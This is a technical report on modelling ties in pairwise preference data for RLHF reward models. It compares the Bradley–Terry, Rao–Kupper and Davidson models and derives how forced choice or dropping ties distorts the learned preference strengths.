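# Modelling ties in preference learning when the reward model assumes the wrong preference model

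## How reward models learn from pairwise choices, and what happens to ties

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people like better. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare responses, the reward model learns from their comparisons, and the language model then learns to produce responses with a high reward. Most of this work uses the Bradley–Terry model (BT), a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. BT assumes that every comparison has a winner. People often find two chatbot answers equally good, but BT has no outcome for a tie, so developers have to deal with ties before training starts.

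### From a labelled pair to a reward

Take a prompt $x$ and two responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, usually samples from the same language model. A labeler reads both and picks one. BT explains the pick by supposing that each response has a latent reward $r(x,y)$, a number nobody observes, and that the chance of picking the first response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

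Here $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, call the difference $\Delta$ the *preference strength*. Below, $\Delta$ stands for the true value and $\hat\Delta$ for the value a trained model assigns. (Their introduction prints the BT probability as $\sigma(-\Delta)$, a slip of sign; the fraction beside it equals $\sigma(\Delta)$.)

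A preference strength of 1 gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) = 0.73$, so 73 labelers in 100 should pick the first response. A strength of 0 gives an even split, and a strength of 3 gives 95 in 100. Conversely, a 73–27 vote implies a strength of about 1. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the strength unchanged, so the reward of a single response has no meaning on its own. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) therefore set the zero point themselves, by shifting the rewards so that responses written by their labelers averaged zero.

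Training adjusts the network so that the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Write $y_w$ for the response the labeler preferred and $y_l$ for the other one. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the choices under BT:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

If the model rates the two responses equal, the loss is 0.69. If it puts the winner ahead by 1, the loss falls to 0.31, and if it puts the winner behind by 1, the loss rises to 1.31. The loss never reaches zero, so if a pair always got the same label, training would keep pushing the two rewards apart. Conflicting labels prevent this. For example, when 27 labelers in 100 pick the other response, the average loss is lowest at $\hat\Delta \approx 1$. The size of a learned preference strength therefore depends entirely on how often labels disagree, and anything that changes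 that rate changes the strength.

Labelers often disagree. In the study by Ouyang and colleagues, they agreed with each other 73% of the time. Each labeler ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, and every pair in the ranking was used as a comparison, giving up to 36 per ranking. Few pairs in such a dataset have enough labels to estimate preferences by counting votes, so the network has to pool evidence from similar pairs.

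### From the reward to the trained model

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model is the *policy*, written $\pi(y\mid x)$: the probability of producing response $y$ to prompt $x$. Training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the same language model before this stage:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

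The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty on that difference. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which a policy produces responses that the reward model scores highly but people do not like.

This problem has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one:

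$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The policy's odds of producing one response over another equal the reference odds times $e^{\hat\Delta/\beta}$, so they depend on the size of the learned preference strength $\hat\Delta$ as well as its sign. A reward model could therefore rank every pair correctly and still make the policy favour the better response too strongly or too weakly.

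Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that solution to do away with the separate reward network. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log[\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)] + \beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, but it is the same for both members of a pair and cancels in the difference:

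$$\hat\Delta = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

DPO puts this expression into the BT loss and trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, so the policy encodes the reward. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value Liu and colleagues use, a policy that doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser has a $\hat\Delta$ of only 0.14, which corresponds to a 53% chance that a labeler picks the winner (own calculation). Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, point out that the formula for $\hat\Delta$ does not depend on BT, so a different model of choice, including one that allows ties, can replace BT in the loss.

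### Three exits for a tie

The way developers collect comparisons normally produces some near-equal pairs. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, drew both responses from a single policy, so many pairs were similar. They wrote that such pairs have no unambiguous right answer, and that labelers still disagreed significantly on them when they understood the task in much the same way.

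Liu and colleagues give examples from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic. In one, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. The preferred response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user is looking for. Ten reward models that Wang and colleagues had trained on the dataset gave this pair an average preference strength of 0.0027, with a standard deviation of 0.22. This is indirect evidence of a tie, since the models assumed BT and no person said that the responses were equal, but a person reading them would probably say so.

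When $\Delta = 0$, BT predicts an even vote between the two responses, but it cannot represent a single labeler who answers "equal". It spreads all its probability over two outcomes, so a third has probability zero however similar the responses are.

Under *forced choice*, labelers cannot report a tie. A labeler who finds neither response better must still pick one, and Liu and colleagues assume that this labeler picks each response with probability one half.

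A *split tie* keeps the answer and counts it as half a win for each response. In the loss, the tied pair contributes

$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(\hat\Delta) - \tfrac12\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$$

This is also the average loss when a coin flip decides a forced choice (own derivation). With probability one half, $y_1$ is chosen and the loss is $-\log\sigma(\hat\Delta)$; otherwise, $y_2$ is chosen and the loss is $-\log\sigma(-\hat\Delta)$. Since the average losses are equal for every value of $\hat\Delta$, the average gradients are equal too, and with enough data the two treatments lead to the same reward model.

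Splitting a tie and deciding it by coin flip have the same average effect, but the coin flip is noisier. Suppose the model currently holds $\hat\Delta = 1$ for a tied pair. A split tie always gives a gradient of size 0.23 that pulls the value towards zero. A coin flip gives a gradient that either pulls the value down with size 0.73 or pushes it up with size 0.27, which averages to the same downward pull of 0.23. Either way, the pair's expected contribution to the loss is smallest at $\hat\Delta = 0$. This equivalence requires a fair coin. If labelers favored the longer answer or the one on the left, their bias would affect the learned reward.

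A *dropped tie* is a tied pair that the developer deletes before training. The training data then contain no direct evidence that the two responses are equally good, and the remaining labels come only from comparisons in which somebody saw a difference.

Dropping ties and splitting them can give different rewards from the same judgments. Suppose that 100 people compare two responses: 50 prefer the first, 20 prefer the second and 30 find them equal. Splitting the ties evenly gives a 65–35 vote, and the BT loss is minimized at $\hat\Delta = \log(65/35) = 0.62$. Dropping them leaves a 50–20 vote, and the loss is minimized at $\hat\Delta = \log(50/20) = 0.92$, which is about 50% larger (own calculation).

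### What developers have done with ties

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) brought preference learning to deep neural networks. The researchers trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons of video clips one to two seconds long. Contractors could choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". The instructions reserved "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips that the contractor did not understand or found hard to evaluate. A tie entered the database with half the weight on each clip, while "can't tell" kept the comparison out of the database. For a task in which the robot balances a pendulum, the researchers told contractors to expect a lot of ties, because in many pairs the pendulum would have fallen over in both clips.

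Christiano and colleagues also used an artificial judge that knew the game score and declared indifference whenever neither clip had earned any points. They report that such ties never made up a large majority of the data, and that ties give the reward predictor significant information as long as they are not too common. They also modified BT by assuming a 10% chance that a human answers at random, reasoning that people make mistakes at a constant rate even when one clip is far better. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, treated ties the same way, labelling equal clips (0.5, 0.5) and discarding clips that the annotator could not compare.

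Language model researchers also adopted tie splitting. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser, and let raters mark one answer as better than, worse than or as good as another overall. They trained the final reward models on about 16,000 of roughly 21,500 comparisons, treating each tie as a "soft 50%" label. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes the same method as averaging the log-probabilities that each response wins, which is the split-tie formula above.

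Three months after WebGPT, OpenAI took the opposite approach to ties in InstructGPT, although several people worked on both papers. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged labelers to rank outputs of similar quality as tied, but they mention in an appendix that they dropped the ties before training the reward model. OpenAI had therefore paid for judgments of equality that it didn't use to train the reward model. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a later OpenAI paper, describes the reward data for ChatGPT in the plain Bradley-Terry format, as pairs of completions in which the labeler specifies the preferred one.

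By 2024 some developers were removing near-ties earlier, when they chose which pairs to train on. Chen and colleagues quote the technical reports for two families of open models, Llama 3 and Qwen2. Meta's developers trained Llama 3 with DPO on pairs whose chosen response was "significantly better or better" and discarded pairs of similar responses. Qwen2's developers sampled several responses to each prompt and kept only those that a reward model scored highest and lowest, which made close pairs unlikely. Chen and colleagues call this kind of selection effective but wasteful. The practice continues outside chatbots. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) uses BT to train reward models on scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses, and pairs two hypotheses only when a scientist scored one above the other.

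Given this history, Liu and colleagues' claim that conventional preference datasets do not allow ties is too broad. It fits the format that most BT and DPO code expects, a chosen response and a rejected one, but Christiano's contractors, WebGPT's raters and InstructGPT's labelers all had a way to call a tie. In some datasets, then, ties are absent because someone decided to leave them out after the labelling.

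Some human-labelled datasets keep ties. The largest in this literature comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where a user puts a question to two anonymous language models and votes for the better answer. Users who cannot decide can press "tie" or "both are bad". In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people between April 2023 and January 2024, and planned to release more than 100,000 of those votes.

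No single figure for how often people declare a tie would carry over from one dataset to another. Chiang and colleagues deliberately showed users more contests between models of similar quality, which presumably raised the share of ties. The rate also depends on the judge. Because human-labelled ties were scarce and new annotation was expensive, Liu and colleagues had two language models judge whether the responses in each HH-RLHF pair were equally good. Given the same instructions and the same set of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama3-70b labelled 847 as ties (about 0.5%) and Qwen2-72b labelled 3,553 (about 2%). Because both rates come from language models, they don't estimate how often people would declare a tie.

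### Model mismatch

A judge who can perceive ties has three possible verdicts on a pair, but BT describes only two. Forcing a choice or splitting ties reassigns them to the other two verdicts, and dropping ties removes them. In each case, the training data looks like ordinary BT data and doesn't show where ties occurred. Whether the labels still follow BT depends on how the chance of a tie changes as the difference between the two rewards grows. Statisticians have proposed models of this relationship since the 1960s.

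*Model mismatch* is the case in which the preference model assumed in training differs from the one that generated the labels. Unlike a shortage of labels, it can't be fixed by collecting more. Chiang and colleagues, who fit BT to their own votes, cite a classical result that maximum-likelihood estimates under a wrong model still converge as the sample grows. Their random error shrinks, and they approach the values that make the wrong model fit best. For a reward model, those values are preference strengths, and the policy is trained as if they were correct. This raises the question of what a BT reward model learns when the judges could perceive ties.

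## Two probability models that allow ties

Working out what a BT reward model learns from judges who can perceive ties requires a model of when those judges declare a tie. Work on reward models uses two from statistics, one published by P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper in 1967 and the other by Roger Davidson in 1970. Both add one number to BT, the tie parameter, which sets how often ties occur. When it takes its lowest value, both models reduce to BT. But they make different assumptions about judges, so the same votes can imply different preference strengths.

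### A threshold of perception

The Rao–Kupper model starts from a version of BT in which judges make errors. Suppose a judge perceives not the true preference strength $\Delta$ but $\Delta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a random error, and picks $y_1$ whenever the perceived difference is positive. Let the error follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal curve. The chance of picking $y_1$ is then the area under that curve to the right of $-\Delta$:

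$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac14\int_{-\Delta}^{\infty} \operatorname{sech}^2(\varepsilon/2)\, d\varepsilon = \sigma(\Delta)$$

The function under the integral, written with the hyperbolic secant, is the formula for the logistic curve. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) cites his own 1953 paper for this form. On this reading, the 27 labelers in 100 who pick the worse response at $\Delta = 1$ are the ones whose error was below $-1$.

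Rao and Kupper's objection was that a judge whose perception is not very sharp may be unable to express any real preference when the difference is small. They therefore gave the judge a threshold $\alpha \ge 0$. The judge picks $y_1$ if the perceived difference is above $\alpha$, picks $y_2$ if it is below $-\alpha$, and declares a tie if it lies in between. For $y_1$ to win, the error now has to exceed $\alpha - \Delta$ instead of $-\Delta$, so the lower limit of the integral moves up by $\alpha$:

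$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac14\int_{-\Delta+\alpha}^{\infty} \operatorname{sech}^2(\varepsilon/2)\, d\varepsilon = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$$

By symmetry, $y_2$ wins with probability $\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha)$. The tie takes whatever is left:

$$P(y_1 \sim y_2) = 1-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)-\sigma(-\Delta-\alpha) = \sigma(\Delta+\alpha)-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$$

Most papers print these probabilities in terms of $\theta = e^{\alpha}$. Writing $\lambda_1 = e^{r(x,y_1)}$ and $\lambda_2 = e^{r(x,y_2)}$ for the exponentiated rewards, or *strengths*, and putting the difference of the two logistic functions over a common denominator gives

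$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\theta\lambda_2}, \qquad P(y_1 \sim y_2) = \frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2}{(\lambda_1+\theta\lambda_2)(\lambda_2+\theta\lambda_1)}$$

When $\theta = 1$ the threshold is zero, the tie probability vanishes and BT returns.

The threshold $\alpha$ has the same units as the reward. With $\theta = 5$, $\alpha$ is 1.61, so a response needs a true advantage of 1.61 to win half of all votes outright. The judge's error has a standard deviation of about 1.8, so this judge calls a tie whenever the perceived difference is smaller than roughly one standard deviation of its error.

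The threshold $\alpha$ is separate from the error in the judge's perception of the strengths. That error is present even when $\alpha = 0$, and raising $\alpha$ does not change it but only makes the judge more reluctant to name a winner. *TODO* (Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on preference training with three verdicts, conflates the two when it describes $\alpha$ as capturing the uncertainty and noise in the strengths.

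In 1960, W. A. Glenn and H. A. David proposed a threshold model with normally distributed errors instead of logistic ones, so it extends Louis Thurstone's older model of paired comparison. Bradley reports that, without ties, the normal and logistic models give very similar results in applications, so the choice between them matters little here.

### An axiom of choice

Davidson started from the *choice axiom*, a rule about choice probabilities that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959, and made no assumption about perception. Hunter (2004) explains the axiom in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. The chance that an option wins from a large set equals the chance that it wins from a smaller subset containing it, times the chance that the large set's winner comes from that subset. This last factor is the same for any two options in the subset, so the ratio of their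 chances stays fixed whatever else is on offer. If people choose tea over coffee two to one, adding juice to the menu may take customers from both, but those who still choose tea or coffee should split two to one.

BT satisfies the axiom, since the odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ are $\lambda_1/\lambda_2 = e^{\Delta}$. Davidson required the same odds to hold between the two wins when the judge can also declare a tie:

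$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}$$

This fixes how the wins divide between the two responses but leaves the size of the tie open. For that Davidson added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities. The model follows in three lines. The axiom makes the win probabilities $c\lambda_1$ and $c\lambda_2$ for some number $c$. With $2\nu$ as the constant of proportionality, the tie probability is $2\nu\sqrt{c\lambda_1 \cdot c\lambda_2} = 2\nu c\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}$. The three probabilities must add up to one, so $c = 1/(\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2})$, and

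$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}, \qquad P(y_1 \sim y_2) = \frac{2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+2\nu\sqrt{\lambda_1\lambda_2}}$$

Dividing through by $\lambda_1$ gives the win probability as a function of the preference strength alone, $1/(1+e^{-\Delta}+2\nu e^{-\Delta/2})$. Setting $\nu = 0$ gives BT.

Hunter reports that Davidson chose the geometric mean because the logarithms of the strengths place the items' merits on a linear scale. In this report's terms, the geometric mean of two strengths is the exponential of the average of two rewards. A tie then behaves like a third response whose reward is halfway between the other two, plus a bonus of $\log 2\nu$ (own derivation). An arithmetic mean would make the tie probability $\nu/(1+\nu)$ for every pair, so an excellent answer and a useless one would tie as often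 as two identical answers.

The Rao–Kupper model breaks the choice axiom. Dividing its two win probabilities gives

$$\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2)}{P(y_2 \succ y_1)} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_2}\cdot\frac{\lambda_2+\theta\lambda_1}{\lambda_1+\theta\lambda_2}$$

The extra factor equals 1 only if $\theta = 1$ or the strengths are equal. Otherwise it favors the better response. At $\Delta = 1$ and $\theta = 5$, the better response wins 5.1 times as often as the worse one, compared with 2.7 times under the axiom (own calculation).

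The difference comes from the threshold. A judge leans towards the worse response only when their error is larger than the real difference between the responses, and most such errors are only slightly larger. The threshold therefore turns a larger share of the votes for the worse response into ties than of the votes for the better one. At $\Delta = 1$, a threshold with $\theta = 5$ removes about three quarters of the worse response's wins under BT, but only about half of the better response's. Under Davidson's model, both lose the same fraction.

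It is debatable whether breaking the axiom counts against Rao and Kupper's model. The axiom is an assumption about choosing among options, and "equally good" is a judgment about the two options rather than a third option like juice. Rao and Kupper's threshold seems more natural for a labeler comparing two answers. Davidson's model is convenient because the reward difference is still the log-odds of one answer winning rather than the other. Only data can show whether actual ties follow either model.

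### The same tie rate at zero, different rates elsewhere

When the two rewards are equal, the tie probability is $(\theta-1)/(\theta+1)$ under Rao–Kupper and $\nu/(1+\nu)$ under Davidson, so the models agree there when $\nu = (\theta-1)/2$. The table uses $\theta = 5$ and $\nu = 2$, which both give a tie probability of 2/3 at equal rewards. The BT rows are for comparison (own calculation, rounded to three places).

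| $\Delta$ | Model | Better response wins | Tie | Worse response wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bradley–Terry | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0 | Rao–Kupper, $\theta=5$ | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 0 | Davidson, $\nu=2$ | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 1 | Bradley–Terry | 0.731 | 0 | 0.269 |
| 1 | Rao–Kupper, $\theta=5$ | 0.352 | 0.579 | 0.069 |
| 1 | Davidson, $\nu=2$ | 0.264 | 0.639 | 0.097 |
| 3 | Bradley–Terry | 0.953 | 0 | 0.047 |
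| 3 | Rao–Kupper, $\theta=5$ | 0.801 | 0.189 | 0.010 |
| 3 | Davidson, $\nu=2$ | 0.515 | 0.460 | 0.026 |

(In the rows for $\Delta = 0$ neither response is better, and the two win columns simply stand for $y_1$ and $y_2$.)

As $\Delta$ grows, the tie probability falls much more slowly in Davidson's model than in the Rao–Kupper model. For large $\Delta$, Davidson's tie probability shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\Delta/2}$, because the imaginary third response trails the better one by only half the reward difference. The Rao–Kupper tie probability shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\Delta}$. With the settings in the table, ties fall from two thirds to one third of verdicts at $\Delta \approx 2.2$ under Rao–Kupper, but not until $\Delta \approx 4.1$ under Davidson. At $\Delta = 6$, BT predicts that the worse response wins one vote in 400, so a tie would be strange. With $\nu$ this high, Davidson's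 model still predicts a tie 17% of the time, against 1% for Rao–Kupper.

Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, provides a framework that closely relates the two models. He treats verdicts as steps on an ordered scale, which can be as coarse as "worse, equal, better" or have finer grades of preference. One of his models applies the logistic function to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of "equal or better". With three verdicts, it is the Rao–Kupper model, whose two cumulative curves are $\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$ and $\sigma(\Delta+\alpha)$. The other applies the logistic function to neighboring verdicts, comparing "better" with "equal" and "equal" with "worse". With three verdicts, it is Davidson's model, and the log-odds in each comparison include the term $\Delta/2$ (own derivation).

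Agresti then fitted both kinds of model to a 1958 experiment in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon, two at a time, on a seven-point scale from strong preference for one to strong preference for the other. Rao and Kupper, Davidson, and Glenn and David had all used the same data as an example in their papers. "No preference" accounts for 43 of the 300 verdicts. Agresti measured lack of fit with a statistic that should be near 53 if a model is right. It was 48.2 for the neighboring-verdict model, 49.8 for the cumulative logistic model and 54.8 for a cumulative model with normal errors, and all three gave the same ranking of the ribbons. All three models fit, but this is weak evidence for any one of them, because many models could fit 300 verdicts spread over ten pairs and seven categories, and rating on a seven-point scale is a different task from making a three-way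 choice.

In all these models, the chance of a tie depends on the difference between the rewards and not on their level, so two excellent answers tie as often as two bad ones with the same difference in reward. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) lets the chance of a tie vary with the level too.

### Names and symbols

The literature on reward models uses several names for the Rao–Kupper model. Liu and colleagues call it the Bradley–Terry model with ties, or BTT, and write $\theta$ for its parameter, as this report does. That name would suit Davidson's model equally well, so checking the formula helps to identify which model is meant. Guo and colleagues call theirs the Tie-rank Oriented Bradley–Terry model, or TOBT, and introduce it as a new model inspired by Rao and Kupper, but its probabilities are exactly those of the Rao–Kupper model, with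 $\phi$ in place of $\theta$. Some training code uses $k$ for the same parameter.

Chen and colleagues use $\nu$ with different subscripts for the two models. Their $\nu_{RK}$ is $\theta$ in this section, and their $\nu_D$ is $\nu$. Hunter uses $\theta$ for both models and writes Davidson's formula without the factor 2, so a Davidson parameter of 4 in his notation is $\nu = 2$ here. Copying a value from one paper into another paper's formula can therefore double or halve the odds of a tie at equal rewards.

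### Estimating the tie parameter

When the dataset records ties, the votes determine the tie parameter. In the earlier example, the first response got 50 votes, the second got 20, and 30 votes were ties. Under Rao–Kupper, the win share of 0.5 means $\Delta-\alpha = 0$, and the loss share of 0.2 means $-\Delta-\alpha = \log(0.2/0.8) = -1.39$. Together these give $\alpha = \Delta = 0.69$, so $\theta = 2$. Under Davidson, the ratio of wins to losses gives $\Delta = \log(50/20) = 0.92$, and the ties give $\nu = 30/(2\sqrt{50\cdot 20}) = 0.47$ (own calculation).

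Both models fit these votes exactly, but their estimates of how much better the first response is differ by a third. One pair can't show which model is better, because two free parameters can always match three shares that add up to 100%. Many pairs provide more evidence for choosing between the models, because each pair has its own preference strength but all of them share one tie parameter, which has to fit the tie rates of both close and lopsided pairs.

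As with BT, the standard method for many pairs is maximum likelihood. Recorded ties enter the likelihood through the tie formula, and we estimate the tie parameter along with the rewards. Hunter alternates between improving the strengths with the tie parameter fixed and improving the tie parameter with the strengths fixed, and no step lowers the likelihood. Under the fitted Davidson model, the expected number of ties in the dataset equals the number recorded. This follows from one of the equations Agresti gives for the neighboring-verdict model.

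Hunter shows that the procedure reaches a unique best estimate if the dataset meets two conditions. It must contain at least one tie, and however the items are split into two groups, some item in each group must have beaten some item in the other. Sports leagues usually meet the second condition by the end of a season, but preference data for language models often don't, because a single response that wins its only comparison violates it. A reward model avoids this problem by pooling evidence from similar pairs. Training can adjust the tie parameter along with the model's other parameters, but Hunter's guarantee no longer applies.

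Researchers have often set the tie parameter by hand. Chen and colleagues assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, which gives $\theta = 3$ and $\nu = 1$. They say that tuning the parameter would probably improve their results, but would require a grid search or known tie probabilities. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$ after finding that performance was fairly insensitive to values between 0.1 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.5$, equally good responses tie 24% of the time, compared with 5% at 0.1 and 38% at 0.8 (own calculation). Because these tie rates differ so much, the insensitivity suggests that their benchmarks provide little evidence about which value is true.

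The share of ties in a dataset depends on the differences in reward within pairs as well as on the tie parameter. With $\theta = 5$, the same judge would declare ties in 67% of pairs if the rewards in each pair were equal, and in 19% if they differed by 3. Two judges can also have different thresholds for the same pairs. The two language models that labelled ties for Liu and colleagues would need different values of $\theta$ if they shared the same underlying rewards, since one found about four times as many ties as the other.

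Estimating the tie parameter requires recorded ties. Without them, every verdict in the data is a win, and under Rao–Kupper a win has probability $\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)$, which falls as $\alpha$ rises. Maximum likelihood therefore sets $\alpha$ to 0 and $\theta$ to 1, and for the same reason sets $\nu$ to 0 in Davidson's model. Both fitted models are then BT, even if the judges found a third of the pairs equal before someone forced a choice or deleted the ties.

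## What a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from data that contained ties

Suppose judges perceive ties, but the dataset contains only winners. If a developer fits BT to unlimited data of this kind, the rewards converge to values we can calculate from how the judges declare ties and how those ties were then handled. Liu and colleagues did this for judges who follow the Rao–Kupper model and break ties by coin flip. They found that the learned preference strengths are too small, which is called attenuation. This result depends on both assumptions. Dropping the ties instead can make the strengths too large, while under Davidson's model dropping them doesn't distort the strengths.

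### Coin flips add noise to the vote

Liu and colleagues treat an ordinary preference dataset as if labelers had first been free to call ties and had then picked a winner for each tied pair by a fair coin flip. The coin flip is their Assumption 4.1.

The share of labels that go to $y_1$ is its outright wins plus half the ties. Under Rao–Kupper, with threshold $\alpha = \log\theta$, this is

$$q(\Delta) = \sigma(\Delta-\alpha) + \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\Delta+\alpha)-\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)\big] = \tfrac12\big[\sigma(\Delta-\alpha)+\sigma(\Delta+\alpha)\big]$$

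So $q$ is the average of two BT curves, one shifted right by the threshold $\alpha$ and the other shifted left. The labels are the same as if the judge had no threshold but had $+\alpha$ or $-\alpha$ added, with equal probability, to every perceived difference (own derivation). A perceived difference larger than $\alpha$ keeps its sign, and a smaller one takes the sign of the added term. Forced choice therefore makes the judge look noisier, and BT fits noisy labels with a small difference in reward.

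If $\theta = 5$ and the true strength is 1, about 35 out of 100 labelers prefer the better response, 7 prefer the worse one and 58 call a tie. Splitting the ties by coin flip makes the vote about 64 to 36. BT fits that vote with a strength of only $\log(0.642/0.358) = 0.58$.

For the general formula, put the two logistic functions in $q$ over a common denominator, and do the same for $1-q$:

$$q = \frac{e^{\Delta}\left(2\theta e^{\Delta}+1+\theta^2\right)}{2(e^{\Delta}+\theta)(1+\theta e^{\Delta})}, \qquad 1-q = \frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{\Delta}}{2(e^{\Delta}+\theta)(1+\theta e^{\Delta})}$$

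BT matches the vote when $\sigma(\hat\Delta) = q(\Delta)$, that is, when $\hat\Delta = \log[q/(1-q)]$. The denominators cancel in the ratio. Dividing what remains, top and bottom, by $2\theta e^{\Delta}$ gives

$$\hat\Delta = g(\Delta) = \log\frac{e^{\Delta}+\kappa}{e^{-\Delta}+\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1+\theta^2}{2\theta}$$

This is Theorem 4.3 of Liu and colleagues in a shorter form. They write it as the true strength plus a bias term:

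$$\hat\Delta = \Delta + \log\frac{2\theta+(1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta}}{1+\theta^2+2\theta e^{-\Delta}}$$

Dividing the top and bottom of their fraction by $2\theta$ gives $(1+\kappa e^{-\Delta})/(\kappa+e^{-\Delta})$. Multiplying the top by $e^{\Delta}$ then brings $\Delta$ inside the logarithm and gives $g(\Delta)$, so the two agree. Without ties, $\theta$ and $\kappa$ are both 1 and $g(\Delta) = \Delta$.

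### How much strength is lost

The function $g$ always increases, so a larger true strength always produces a larger learned one. It also keeps the sign, so for a single pair, a BT model trained on coin-flipped ties still scores the better response higher but underestimates the strength of the preference.

Small strengths shrink by a constant factor, the slope of $g$ at zero:

$$g'(0) = \frac{2}{1+\kappa} = \frac{4\theta}{(1+\theta)^2} = 1-t_0^2, \qquad t_0=\frac{\theta-1}{\theta+1}$$

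Here $t_0$ is the probability that two responses with equal rewards tie. With $\theta = 5$, equal responses tie two thirds of the time and small strengths shrink to 56% of their size. Occasional ties have little effect because $t_0$ is squared (own derivation). Small strengths keep 75% of their size if equal responses tie half the time, and 99% if equal responses tie a tenth of the time.

When the true strength $\Delta$ is large, the learned strength is lower by a nearly fixed amount instead of a fixed share. The worse response gets about $\kappa$ times as many votes as BT would give it at the true strength, so the learned strength is about $\Delta - \log\kappa$. Liu and colleagues prove that the loss never exceeds $\log\kappa$. For $\theta = 5$, this limit is $\log 2.6 = 0.96$. A true strength of 3 is then learned as 2.15 and a true strength of 5 as 4.06, so the share lost falls from 44%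 near zero to 28% at 3 and 19% at 5 (own calculation).

Chess programmers came across the same shrinkage factor more than a decade earlier. The program BayesElo rates chess players and engines using a threshold for draws, which users set in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings. A difference of 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. In the forum discussion *Ordo vs. Bayeselo* (Laskos and Michel, 2012), Michel found from plots that a threshold of 200 points with a scale parameter of 0.730126 made the program's curve match the slope of the ordinary logistic curve. A threshold of 200 points is $\theta = 10^{200/400} = \sqrt{10}$, for which $4\theta/(1+\theta)^2$ is 0.730126 (own calculation).

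Michel also concluded that, after this rescaling, the two curves showed no visible difference unless the players' ratings were very far apart, which is a fair reason not to overstate the bias. At $\theta = \sqrt{10}$, the learned strength is 0.73 of the true strength when $\Delta$ is near zero, 0.75 at $\Delta = 1$ and 0.83 at $\Delta = 3$ (own calculation). Much of the distortion is a change of units, which does not affect the order of the responses. The rest is the rise in this ratio as the true strength increases.

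Liu and colleagues argue that the loss of preference strength is substantial in the range where most pairs fall. In HH-RLHF, the ten reward models that Wang and colleagues trained gave 83.6% of the pairs an average strength between −0.6 and 2.94. But these models used BT, so if the theorem applies to them, the measured strengths are already attenuated and the true strengths cover a wider range. With $\theta = 5$, the true strengths would run from −1.03 to 3.85, and BT would have removed 42% of the strength at the lower end and 24% at the upper end (own calculation).

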